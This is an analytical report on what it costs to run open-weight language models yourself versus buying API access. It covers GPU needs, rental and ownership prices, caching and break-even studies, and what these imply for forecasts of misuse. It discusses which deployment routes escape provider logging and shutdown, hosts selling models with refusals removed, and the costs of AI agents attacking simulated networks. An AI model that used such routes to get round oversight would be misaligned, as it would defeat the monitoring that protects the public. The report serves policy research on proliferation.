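# What it costs to run open-weight AI models instead of buying API access, and what that means for forecasts of proliferation

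## Open weights, API access and the question of who can use a model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions are good. The weights hold what the model has learned, so whoever has a copy of them has the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service run by the developer or a partner. Programmers and businesses usually use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests over the internet, and they pay according to how much text the model reads and writes. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI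 Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies. These models, which include GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, generally trail the best closed models by some months.

Open-weight models are usually less open than open source software, which normally comes with its code and few limits on its use. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code. Some also attach restrictive licences, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note of Meta's Llama models in the *International AI Safety Report*. These limits on openness matter less for misuse, because the weights are enough to run a model and change its behaviour, and a licence offers weak protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

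### From file to working model

To get an answer from a model's weights, a computer has to run the model, a process called inference. The model handles text in tokens, fragments that average a little less than an English word, and writes one token at a time. For each new token, the computer passes all the text so far through the weights, which takes a vast number of multiplications and additions. A page of output takes several hundred passes. Reading the weights from a disk each time would be far too slow, so operators load them into the fast memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic.

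The number of GPUs needed depends first on the size of the model's weights, which is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. At one byte each, the weights fill 744 gigabytes. By a rule of thumb in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), inference needs about a fifth more memory than the model itself, or roughly 890 gigabytes in total. An Nvidia H200, a GPU built for data centres, has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven. Servers commonly come with eight, and Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* also gives eight as the number for running the model privately. Processing long documents takes more memory, because the machine also stores intermediate results for all the text it has read. For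 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Beyond Release* puts that extra storage at 123 gigabytes when the input is as long as the model allows.

Operators can shrink the file by quantisation, which means storing each number less precisely. Using four bits per parameter instead of eight would halve the size of GLM-5.2's weights, so the model would fit on about four cards, though usually with some loss of quality. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) describes a much smaller system that could run on a desktop PC because it used four-bit weights. Some models also reduce computation by using only some of their parameters at a time. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for any one token, according to Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). This makes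 each token quicker to compute but does much less to reduce memory use, since the next token may need different parameters and the whole model ordinarily has to stay loaded.

Some open-weight models are small enough for anyone to run on a personal device, but Hadley notes that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is out of reach for an individual with hardware at home. Running models between these sizes takes a good deal of practical knowledge about choosing machines, installing the serving software and keeping it working. Free tools have made this easier for everyone, including malicious users.

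### Four ways to get a model's output

Few people who use an open-weight model need to do any of this themselves, because someone else may already have done it and be selling the result. The four ways to use a model differ in how they divide the costs, who can monitor users, and who can stop them.

| Route | What the user pays for | Who can see the use | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed API | Tokens; the developer carries machines, storage and maintenance | The developer, or the partner that resells the model | The developer or partner, for every user at once if need be |
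| Hosted open-weight model | Tokens, or reserved capacity | The host | The host, on its own service only |
| Rented hardware | Machine hours, busy or idle, and the work of setting up | The cloud company sees an account, a payment and a busy machine, but ordinarily not the text | The cloud company can close the account; the user can start again elsewhere |
| Owned hardware | Machines, electricity, upkeep and the work of setting up | Only the operator | Nobody, short of seizing the machines |

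The developer of a closed model can cut off everyone's access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and the same day it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. The statement adds that Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days so that it can study and stop attempts to get round the safeguards.

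This kind of record-keeping deters some people even when the provider blocks nothing. Saxe argues that before GLM-5.2, attackers could keep opening fake accounts and talk a closed model into helping them, but their methods and targets stayed in the provider's logs for investigators to find later. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes abuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, shows what a developer can reconstruct from its own service. But the logs can misidentify users, since someone using a stolen API key appears as the key's owner.

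To a customer, a hosted open-weight model looks much like a closed one. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so for eleven days outsiders could reach it only as they would a closed model. Selling access to a model that is also free to download is an ordinary business. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) takes Alibaba's Qwen, sold through the company's own cloud, as its main example, and IBM does the same with its Granite models. The paper also notes that a company running the weights independently does not buy the developer's service. Such a company is also outside the developer's monitoring. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen, covering the launch for Reuters, report critics' response that such safeguards are harder to enforce once other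 people can download and alter the model. Any company with enough GPUs can host the model and set its own rules, so a ban by one host has little effect on a user if another sells the same model.

Hosting and renting sometimes overlap. Alibaba also sells Qwen as a dedicated deployment billed by capacity and time, which is close to renting machines with the model already installed. When users self-host on a rented machine, they supply the weights and software, and the cloud company supplies only the computer. Renting requires an account, so the company still knows something about the customer and can close the account. It would have to look inside the customer's machine to learn what the model was doing.

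Operators who run a model on their own hardware pay most of the cost before producing any tokens, but no outside party keeps a log or can withdraw the service. Governments can still act further up the supply chain, and Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models if they apply at the right chokepoints.

### A copy that nobody can withdraw

The absence of an outside party is also much of the reason people want open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the benefits: users can host a model privately without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own tasks, build on a base that no provider can change or retire, and do safety research that requires the weights. The queuing-network team had such reasons in mind. Commercial prices, licences and model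 behaviour change over time, which makes results hard to reproduce, and rules on health data may prevent a hospital from using an outside service at all. Bengio and colleagues add that open weights let people with few resources adapt a model they could never have afforded to train, for example to a minority language.

However, a developer cannot take back a release of open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, says that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these with a downloaded copy. Özcan and colleagues say that open weights come with "no undo button". AISI agrees, while fully acknowledging the benefits of open weights. The benefits and risks it describes have the same source, which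 is that nobody can switch off a downloaded model, whether a hospital or a fraudster relies on it.

### From release to harm

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, including those who would misuse it. Discussion of it often treats four events as one: a developer releases the weights, someone obtains a copy, someone runs the model, and someone does harm with it. Solaiman and colleagues draw the underlying distinction between release, which makes a component available, and access, which depends on having the resources and skill to use it and on its being useful once running.

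Downloading a released model costs very little, since it takes only an internet connection and some disk space. Blocking downloads can still help, at least for a while. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues judge to be a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* likewise says that halting downloads can slow the spread. But a determined person will find another copy. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a system in which users share pieces of a file with each other. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, cites this release to show that a model can spread without being hosted on a platform.

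Running an open-weight model takes GPUs, electricity and skilled labour, so cost mainly limits who can operate a model, not who can hold a copy. Download counts therefore don't show how many people can run one. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. Someone who downloads the smallest may well be running it on a laptop, while a download of the largest may come from a company with a server room or from a curious person who can store the model but not run it.

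People who can run a model will not necessarily be able or willing to do harm with it. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and worry more about the few who are highly motivated. Hadley, who works on terrorism, adds that adoption is a psychological and organisational process that is slow in the wider economy, and that terrorist groups are not obviously more agile than anyone else.

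A customer of a hosted model can use it as fully as the host allows without holding a copy or buying a GPU. The host pays to run the model and spreads the cost over all its customers. The number of people who can use a model may therefore be far smaller than the number of copies but far larger than the number of machines running it.

### Two ways to miscount

Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Estimating it requires knowing how many more people could do something harmful as a result of the release, and estimates of that number can be too high or too low.

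A forecast of how many people could misuse an open-weight model will be too high if it counts every copy as a capable user. Hadley complains that writing on AI and terrorism covers what is technically possible far more than what terrorists are likely to adopt. A forecast that goes straight from "the weights are public" to "any group can now do this" has the same fault, and may overcount misusers because it ignores what it costs to operate a model.

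Forecasts of how many people could misuse an open-weight model may be too low if they treat the price of hardware as a fixed limit on access and ignore cheap hosting. Hadley calls the size of a very large model "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", and that barrier falls when somebody with the means decides to serve the model to others. Hadley worries that a host in a permissive jurisdiction will sell a frontier model, with its refusals removed, to anyone with an account. Saxe expected an underground market in hosted models to grow alongside the existing ones in malware and stolen credentials. Both made these predictions in the summer of 2026.

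The same argument can contain both errors. Hadley holds that a frontier model without safeguards, on private hardware, is accessible, cheap, simple to use and hard to detect, and therefore close to an ideal tool for terrorists. That is persuasive for a small model, but for the largest ones it conflicts with Hadley's own remark about hardware at home, because a lone user would have to go to a host, which means an account, a payment and somebody who can read the requests. A criminal group that can pay for eight H200s could run GLM-5.2 without a host, but most individuals could not. One reader who commented on Saxe's post was surprised that DeepSeek's V4 models had not caught on more with malicious users, and guessed that big models are still hard to deploy and that outside hosts may be watching. This is only a guess, but a forecast would have to account for both obstacles.

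## What it costs to run a model on your own hardware

A machine costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so two people running the same open-weight model on the same machine can pay very different amounts per token, depending on how much they use it. Estimating that cost starts with the size of the machine, which depends mostly on how much memory the model needs.

### How many GPUs a model needs

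One copy of a model needs enough GPU memory to hold its weights and its working memory, the space for text in progress. Dividing that total by the memory of one GPU and rounding up gives the number of GPUs needed. If one copy cannot keep up with demand, the operator has to run another complete copy on additional GPUs. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) includes this step in its cost formula. Hardware costs therefore rise in jumps, and someone who wants ten answers a day pays for a full copy, as does a company with a thousand users.

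The formula in *From Hype to ROI* reserves two bytes per parameter, and the paper treats its result as an upper bound. Developers now often publish their models at one byte per parameter or less. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a recipe for running that model with the free serving software vLLM, puts the memory needed at 1,786 gigabytes with two bytes per parameter, 893 with one, and 558 for a version that stores most parameters in four bits. The smallest version runs only on Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 GPUs. (Counts of the model's parameters vary slightly, from 743 billion in the recipe to 753 billion in a catalogue entry from NVIDIA.)

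GLM-5.2, like Kimi K2, uses far fewer parameters for each token (about 39 billion) than it has to keep in memory. This design is called a mixture of experts because the developer divides most of the parameters into groups, or experts.

The table compares GLM-5.2 with a smaller and a larger model of the same kind. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b stores most of its 117 billion parameters in about four bits each, so it fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but according to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* its experts are also stored at four bits per parameter, so it takes up only about a fifth more space than GLM-5.2 does at one byte per parameter. The rents are based on median on-demand prices for November 2026 from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the posted prices of 75 providers.

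| Model | Parameters, total and active | Size of weights | Machine | Rent per hour | Rent for a 730-hour month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion, 5 billion | 65 GB | One H100 | $3.92 | about $2,900 |
| GLM-5.2 | about 750 billion, 39 billion | about 750 GB at one byte each | Eight H200s | $36.88 | about $26,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | 865–893 GB | Eight B200s | $63.92 | about $46,700 |

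The newest models are even larger. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory, more than the 1,128 gigabytes in a server with eight H200s.

Compression helps anyone short of hardware, but its effect on quality is less certain. NVIDIA (2026) compared its own four-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek's release on six benchmarks, and the scores differed by less than two points in either direction. But DeepSeek's release already stores the experts in four bits, so the test compares two four-bit formats and is little evidence of how much quality is lost in going from eight bits to four.

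Working memory limits how many people can use the machine at once and how much text each can supply. The cloud company Vultr loaded GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2 with 744 billion parameters, onto eight B200s and had room left to hold about 691,000 tokens of text at a time. That is enough for about 270 requests of 2,500 tokens each, or for about ten software agents that each keep 64,000 tokens of code and notes in memory. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight H200s, memory is so tight that NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* caps each conversation at about 86,000 tokens, while eight B200s allow the full million. The vLLM recipe spreads the model over the H200s differently and reaches 800,000 tokens, so a skilled operator can make do with somewhat less hardware.

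### From the hourly bill to the price of a token

Once the machine is running, the cost per token depends on how many tokens it processes in an hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens per hour at full load ÷ utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a machine's possible throughput that its users need. Suppose a machine costs $24 an hour and can process 10,000 tokens a second. At full load it processes 36 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.67. At 5% utilisation the hourly bill is the same but the machine processes only 1.8 million tokens, so a million tokens cost about $13.

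A GPU at full load serves many requests at once. To produce a token, it has to read the model's weights from its memory, and with a single user it spends much of its time on that reading. Serving software therefore batches requests, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them. The testing firm Signal65 ran gpt-oss-120b on one H200 and measured 190 output tokens a second for a single request and 2,668 in total for 128 simultaneous requests (*AI On-Premises*, 2025). At the current median rent of $4.61 an hour, batching cuts the cost of a million output tokens from $6.74 to $0.48, but the speed of each request falls from 190 tokens a second to 21.

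Mixture-of-experts models depend even more on batching. An operator of DeepSeek V4 Pro pays for enough GPUs to hold 1.6 trillion parameters, but generating each token of a single request uses only 49 billion of them.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that continuously tests AI hardware, has measured throughput at realistic speeds. Its results, combined with current rents, replace the invented inputs. Its *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* gives 8,973 tokens a second on one GPU, counting input and output together, when each request has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens and each user receives 50 tokens a second. For the largest model, *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives 1,599 tokens a second per GPU under the same conditions, or about 12,800 for a server of eight.

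| Machine | Cost per million tokens when full | Half used | 5% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: $24 an hour, 10,000 tokens a second | $0.67 | $1.33 | $13.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b on one H100 at $3.92 an hour | $0.12 | $0.24 | $2.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B200s at $63.92 an hour | $1.39 | $2.78 | $27.76 |

SemiAnalysis' own figures are much lower, at $0.036 for gpt-oss-120b and $0.30 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because they use what a GPU hour costs the largest cloud companies. A small customer pays the posted price, and in early November 2026 Sarı found an H200 for $2.09 an hour at one provider and $13.78 at another. At those rates, a server for GLM-5.2 costs between $17 and $110 an hour. Machines can also be hard to find. Only 15% of the B200 listings in Sarı's data had confirmed availability, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that there was almost nothing to rent in early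 2026.

Owning a server costs less per hour than renting one if the owner keeps it long enough. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) estimates that eight B300s cost $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $23 an hour. Renting eight B300s at Sarı's on-demand median costs about $75 an hour, so a year and a half of continuous rental costs about as much as five years of ownership. But the owner commits the money for all five years. *The Reasoning Tax* warns that its cost per token assumes enough work to keep the machine busy, and that API access may remain the better choice for occasional or uneven use.

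The cost per token also depends on the kind of token. A machine reads input much faster than it writes output, and it can largely skip text it has already processed and kept. Software agents resend the same growing history at every step, so most of their input is cached. On that kind of work, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports 71,955 tokens a second per GPU, which costs less than $0.04 per million tokens at the median rent of $9.32 an hour. The table's figure for the same model is $1.39, nearly forty times as much. The newer GPU explains some of the difference, but most of it comes from counting cached tokens, which take little processing. A quoted cost per million tokens therefore means little without the mix of tokens behind it.

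NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2* shows what it costs to run agents on a server for a model of this size. The benchmark replays an agent's work, with about 64,000 input tokens for every 400 output tokens and 90% of the input cached. NVIDIA ran it on GLM-5.3, which uses the same recipe as GLM-5.2. Each H200 produced about 61 output tokens a second, so eight of them produce about 1.75 million an hour, at $21 per million. That price includes processing about 160 input tokens for each output token, and one step of an agent's work costs less than a cent. The server was handling only about eleven requests at a time, so high utilisation no longer requires many people. One person running a dozen or so agents without pause could keep it reasonably busy, although real agents also spend time waiting for other programs to finish.

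### What an idle machine costs

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measures how much the cost per token changes with demand. Chitral Patil, an engineer at the American insurer GEICO who did the research independently, first surveyed more than fifteen public cost calculators. Over 90% of them asked only for a model and a number of tokens, and so assumed that the GPU would be busy. Patil then rented H100s and ran three open-weight models, each at two levels of precision, sending between one and 200 requests a second. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output.

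Cost varied most for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, run at one byte per parameter. On the same GPU at the same rent, a million output tokens cost $0.21 when the GPU was fully loaded and 36 times as much at one request a second. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, the cost fell from $7.60 at one request a second to $0.79 at ten and $0.31 at a hundred. The two models cost about the same at one request a second because both GPUs were mostly idle.

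*When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, Patil's post for GEICO, reports a range of $0.21 to $15.25 across all models and loads. The top figure is for Mixtral 8x7B, which needed two GPUs, so the 36-fold swing better measures the effect of demand alone. Even 36-fold is too low for a small user, because one request a second around the clock is about 2 billion tokens a month. Patil calls this load near idle, but few individuals or small groups would come close to it.

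Users who can wait can close some of the gap. Llama reached its lowest cost only when half the users waited more than two seconds for the first word. When Patil required 99% of requests to start within 300 milliseconds and keep up a steady pace after that, the lowest cost rose by between 13% and 91%, depending on the model. A company with a chat service has to accept that increase, but someone with work to run overnight can let requests pile up until the machine is full.

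Renting also lets a user avoid paying for idle time by shutting the machine down, but the model then has to be loaded again at the next start. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes one and a half to three hours to download on first use, according to NVIDIA's recipe, and up to 90 minutes more to load. At $64 an hour, someone who rents the machine before downloading the weights could spend almost $290 before the model produces its first token, though storing the weights on a cheap disk beforehand would avoid much of that.

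Renting that server for a day costs about $1,500, and renting the server for GLM-5.2 costs about $900. Someone who needs only a million tokens would pay a very high price per token, but would pay nothing beyond the day's rental. IntuitionLabs collected estimates of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s in August 2026, several hundred times the cost of a day's rental. A forecast that treats the purchase price as the barrier to private use will therefore overstate that barrier.

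### When buying hardware pays off

The usual way to compare self-hosting with API access is to calculate when a purchased machine has saved its own price. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, did this for nine open-weight models. Their calculation has five steps:

- Hardware cost = number of GPUs × price of a GPU
- Monthly electricity = number of GPUs × power × operating hours × price per kilowatt-hour
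- Monthly capacity = tokens per second × operating hours × 3,600
- Monthly API bill = capacity × (one third of the input price + two thirds of the output price)
- Months to break even = hardware cost ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity)

The API bill is what a closed developer would charge for all the tokens the machine could produce in a month. Pan and colleagues count 54 scenarios, pairing nine open-weight models with six commercial APIs, but their tables price only five APIs, which gives 45 results. The shortest break-even time is 0.3 months, for small models on a $2,000 gaming GPU compared with Claude 4 Opus, which then cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The longest is 69.3 months, for Kimi K2 compared with GPT-5. Medium-sized models, on one or two A100s costing $15,000 each, broke even in 2.3 to 34 months.

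The Kimi K2 result is easy to reproduce. The study gives the model sixteen A100s, which cost $240,000 and produce 800 tokens a second, or 507 million a month. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the mixed price is $7.08 and the monthly bill for that volume is about $3,590. Electricity takes off about $170. At a saving of roughly $3,420 a month, the hardware pays for itself in about 70 months, close to the published figure. (The text assumes 160 operating hours a month, but the stated capacity implies 176, which changes little.)

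The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on assuming that the owner needs every token the machine can produce. Pan and colleagues describe 50 million tokens a month as an extremely high volume, yet that many tokens would have cost $354 on GPT-5. At that rate, a $240,000 machine would take more than 56 years to pay for itself, before any electricity. The small models have the same problem. Pan and colleagues recommend them to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and promise a return within about three months, but a business using 10 million would save at most $71 a month against GPT-5 and would need more than two years to recover $2,000.

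Pan and colleagues also assume two output tokens for every input token and call this typical of real workloads. The other measurements here have more input than output: Patil used two input tokens per output token, SemiAnalysis about eight, and NVIDIA's agents 160. Because input is cheaper to buy, reversing the study's ratio lowers the API bill and lengthens the break-even time for Kimi K2 from 70 months to more than ten years. The actual increase would be somewhat smaller, because the same machine would also process more tokens with more input and less output.

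Their hardware figure covers only the GPUs. In the estimates that IntuitionLabs collected, an eight-GPU H100 server costs about a quarter more than its eight GPUs alone. The figure also excludes staff and maintenance, which the study leaves to future work. The saving is at most $3,420 a month, so paying someone more than that to look after the machine would eliminate it.

Other assumptions make self-hosting look worse than it is. The study assumes that two A100s generate 220 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b, close to the 190 that Signal65 measured for a single request on one H200. An operator with many users would batch their requests and get far more tokens from the same hardware. The study also assumes that the model needs two GPUs, when OpenAI's compressed version fits on one, and that the machine runs only during office hours. If batching gave the Kimi K2 machine ten times the throughput,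 and its owner had customers for all of it, the hardware would pay for itself in about seven months. The study is therefore too pessimistic about self-hosting for a company that sells access to thousands of people, though it is too optimistic for nearly everyone else.

More recent studies also show that the savings from self-hosting depend heavily on volume. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates that an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to break even at a million tokens a day, but only about 290 days at 30 million a day, which the paper describes as moderate use for a small team. For a rented A100 at $3.07 an hour, *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) finds that self-hosting would need at least 3.7 billion tokens a month to match an API charging $0.60 per million, and 14.9 billion to match one charging $0.15. The GPU managed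 only about 288 million tokens a month at 70% utilisation, so on these figures self-hosting would not be worthwhile at any level of demand. However, that capacity is equivalent to less than 160 tokens a second at full load. SemiAnalysis and Signal65 measured thousands of tokens a second on newer GPUs, which suggests that better batching would close much of the gap.

Not all API prices have fallen since Pan and colleagues did their analysis. They used prices of $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $15 for Claude 4 Sonnet. In mid-2026, Patil found the successors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $12 and $15. But discounts have lowered the bill for many customers. Patil notes that developers now charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for cached input and about half for work that can wait. If everything were half price, Kimi K2's break-even time would rise from 70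 months to nearly 150.

A more basic problem is that Pan and colleagues compare open-weight models only with closed ones, and their price table leaves the API column for the open-weight models blank. A buyer can also get gpt-oss-120b from a hosting company, and one such host, Clarifai, advertises a blended price of $0.16 per million tokens. At that price, the 139 million tokens a month that Pan and colleagues expect from two A100s would cost about $22. By their formula, the electricity alone would cost $21, so the $30,000 of GPUs would save about a dollar a month. Even if batching produced ten times as many tokens in the same working hours, and the owner needed them all, the hardware would take about twelve years to pay for itself.

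## What it costs to buy access by the token

A host such as Clarifai can sell tokens for about what a private owner would spend on electricity to make them, because it pools demand from many customers. Suppose each customer sends requests 5% of the time, independently of the others. A customer with a private machine would leave it idle the other 95%. A host with a hundred customers has five active on average, and if it keeps room for eleven or twelve to cover busier moments, it uses about 43% of its capacity. With 10,000 customers, the average is 500, room for about 565 is enough, and utilisation reaches 88%. Random swings in demand grow only with the square root of the number of customers, so a larger host needs proportionally less spare capacity. It can also batch more requests together.

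Customers tend to work at the same hours, so pooling can't remove every peak in demand. Since 16 August 2026 DeepSeek has charged twice as much during Chinese office hours as at other times, according to its *Models & Pricing*. Other sellers give discounts to customers who can wait. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists 30% off its newest models for background requests with a two-hour deadline and 40% off for those with an eight-hour deadline. The delay lets OpenAI run that work when its machines would otherwise be idle.

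This leaves a small operator little margin on models such as Kimi K2. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of serving them on H200s at $0.32 to $0.39 per million tokens, assuming eight input tokens per output token, no caching, and the $1.22 an hour that an H200 costs the largest cloud companies. At the median rent of $4.61 an hour, the same tokens would cost $1.21 to $1.47. Moonshot's list price for Kimi K2.6, $0.95 for input and $4 for output, averages $1.29 on that mix. So a customer who rented the GPUs and kept them fully used would only match Moonshot's price, while a company with the cheapest hardware could charge the same and keep more than two thirds of the revenue.

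Competition limits how much of that a host can keep. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared the prices of two Llama models with the GPU rent needed to serve them and found that hosts' markup was less than a factor of two. Any company can sell access to an open-weight model for less than its developer charges. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for its GLM-5.2, according to the newsletter item *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Doubleword, an independent host, sells the same model at $0.93 and $3.00, and at about half those prices for batch work.

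Only the developer of a closed model and its partners can sell it, so nobody can undercut the developer in this way. The model's price also has to cover development. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the cost of training a model at $1 million to $400 million, all spent before the first sale. An independent host of open weights pays none of that. *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), by the billing company Solvimon, argues that open weights remove the margin but leave the cost of computing, since an open-weight model needs as much computing as a closed one of the same size. Developers of open-weight models still have to recover their spending. DeepSeek, which is preparing to go public, more than quadrupled the peak price of V4 Pro's output in August (Rai, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, 2026). Its stated reason was "to allocate resources more reasonably".

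### Why cached input decides the bill

Because a software agent resends its history at every step, most of its input qualifies for the cached price. The discount applies only when a request begins exactly like an earlier one, so an agent that puts the current time at the top of its instructions would lose the discount at every step. Caching also shortens the delay, by up to 80% according to *Silent and Costly* (2026).

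Caching saves more when the repeated text is longer. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that it cut API bills by 10% to 45% with a 500-token prompt and by 54% to 89% with a 50,000-token prompt. Some providers offset part of the discount by charging separately to store text in the cache. OpenAI's most capable general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, but $10 per million to store input for half an hour and $20 per million to store it for twelve hours.

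The discount for cached input varies far more than the headline prices do. By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek charged 120 times as much for fresh input as for cached input on V4 Pro, while Z.ai charged about five times as much on GLM-5.2. This difference explains most of the gap between the best-known figures for what hacking with these models costs.

### What AISI's figures measure

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into step by step. In July 2026 it estimated that a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 on either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also compared pairs of models on shorter tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro.

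The $1.19 looks possible at DeepSeek's reduced prices for V4 Pro, but not at the list prices that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave on 1 May. Those were $0.0145 per million tokens of cached input, $1.74 for fresh input and $3.48 for output, so 100 million input tokens would cost $1.45 if all were cached and $174 if none were. DeepSeek was already running a promotion at a quarter of its list prices, and it made the reduction permanent later that month, as Engadget reported in *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*. A DeepSeek page gives the reduced rates, which applied in July, as $0.003625, $0.435 and $0.87. At those rates, 100 million input tokens cost at least $0.36.

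AISI does not publish its mix of tokens, but the prices and the $1.19 bill imply that between 98% and 99% of them were cached input. The table shows what a run with that mix would cost at other rates for the same model. The April rates come from the trade site Parameter, and the last row comes from Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, which covers the model's August update.

| Price list for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cached / fresh / output, per million tokens | 100 million input tokens, all cached | None cached | AISI's run |
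|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, at launch in April 2026 | $0.145 / $1.74 / $3.48 | $14.50 | $174 | about $18 |
| DeepSeek, as listed by CAISI on 1 May | $0.0145 / $1.74 / $3.48 | $1.45 | $174 | $4.76 |
| DeepSeek, in July | $0.003625 / $0.435 / $0.87 | $0.36 | $43.50 | $1.19 |
| DeepSeek, from 16 August, peak hours | $0.044 / $1.32 / $3.96 | $4.40 | $132 | $7 to $8 |
| Doubleword, August version | $0.13 / $1.32 / $3.96 | $13 | $132 | $15 to $17 |

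AISI happened to publish when the model was at its cheapest. Within weeks, the same run cost six or seven times as much at peak hours. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports that the largest price increase, for cached input, was 1,100%.

AISI also applied the developers' advertised prices even though it ran the open-weight models on other companies' services, and it warns that real costs may vary. In the last row, for example, Doubleword matched DeepSeek's peak prices for fresh input and output but charged three times as much for cached input, which doubled the bill. A person who avoids DeepSeek's own service, perhaps because its staff could read the requests, would probably pay more than $1.19.

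Models also make different amounts of progress with the same budget of 100 million tokens. On AISI's main range, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, but V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Claude model. For someone trying to get a result, the relevant figure is cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. At July prices, an Opus run cost about 70 times as much as a V4 Pro run, so V4 Pro would have the lower cost per success unless it succeeded less than about a seventieth as often. At Doubleword's price, an Opus run costs only about five times as much.

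That division assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If a model always gets stuck at the same step, paying for more runs gains nothing. Failed attempts also have no consequences on AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, an attacker whose failed attempt sets off alerts may not get another.

### Why a cheap token can make an expensive task

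CAISI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found comparable in both ability and price. It compared what the two models cost to run on seven benchmarks, counting only the questions both answered correctly. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

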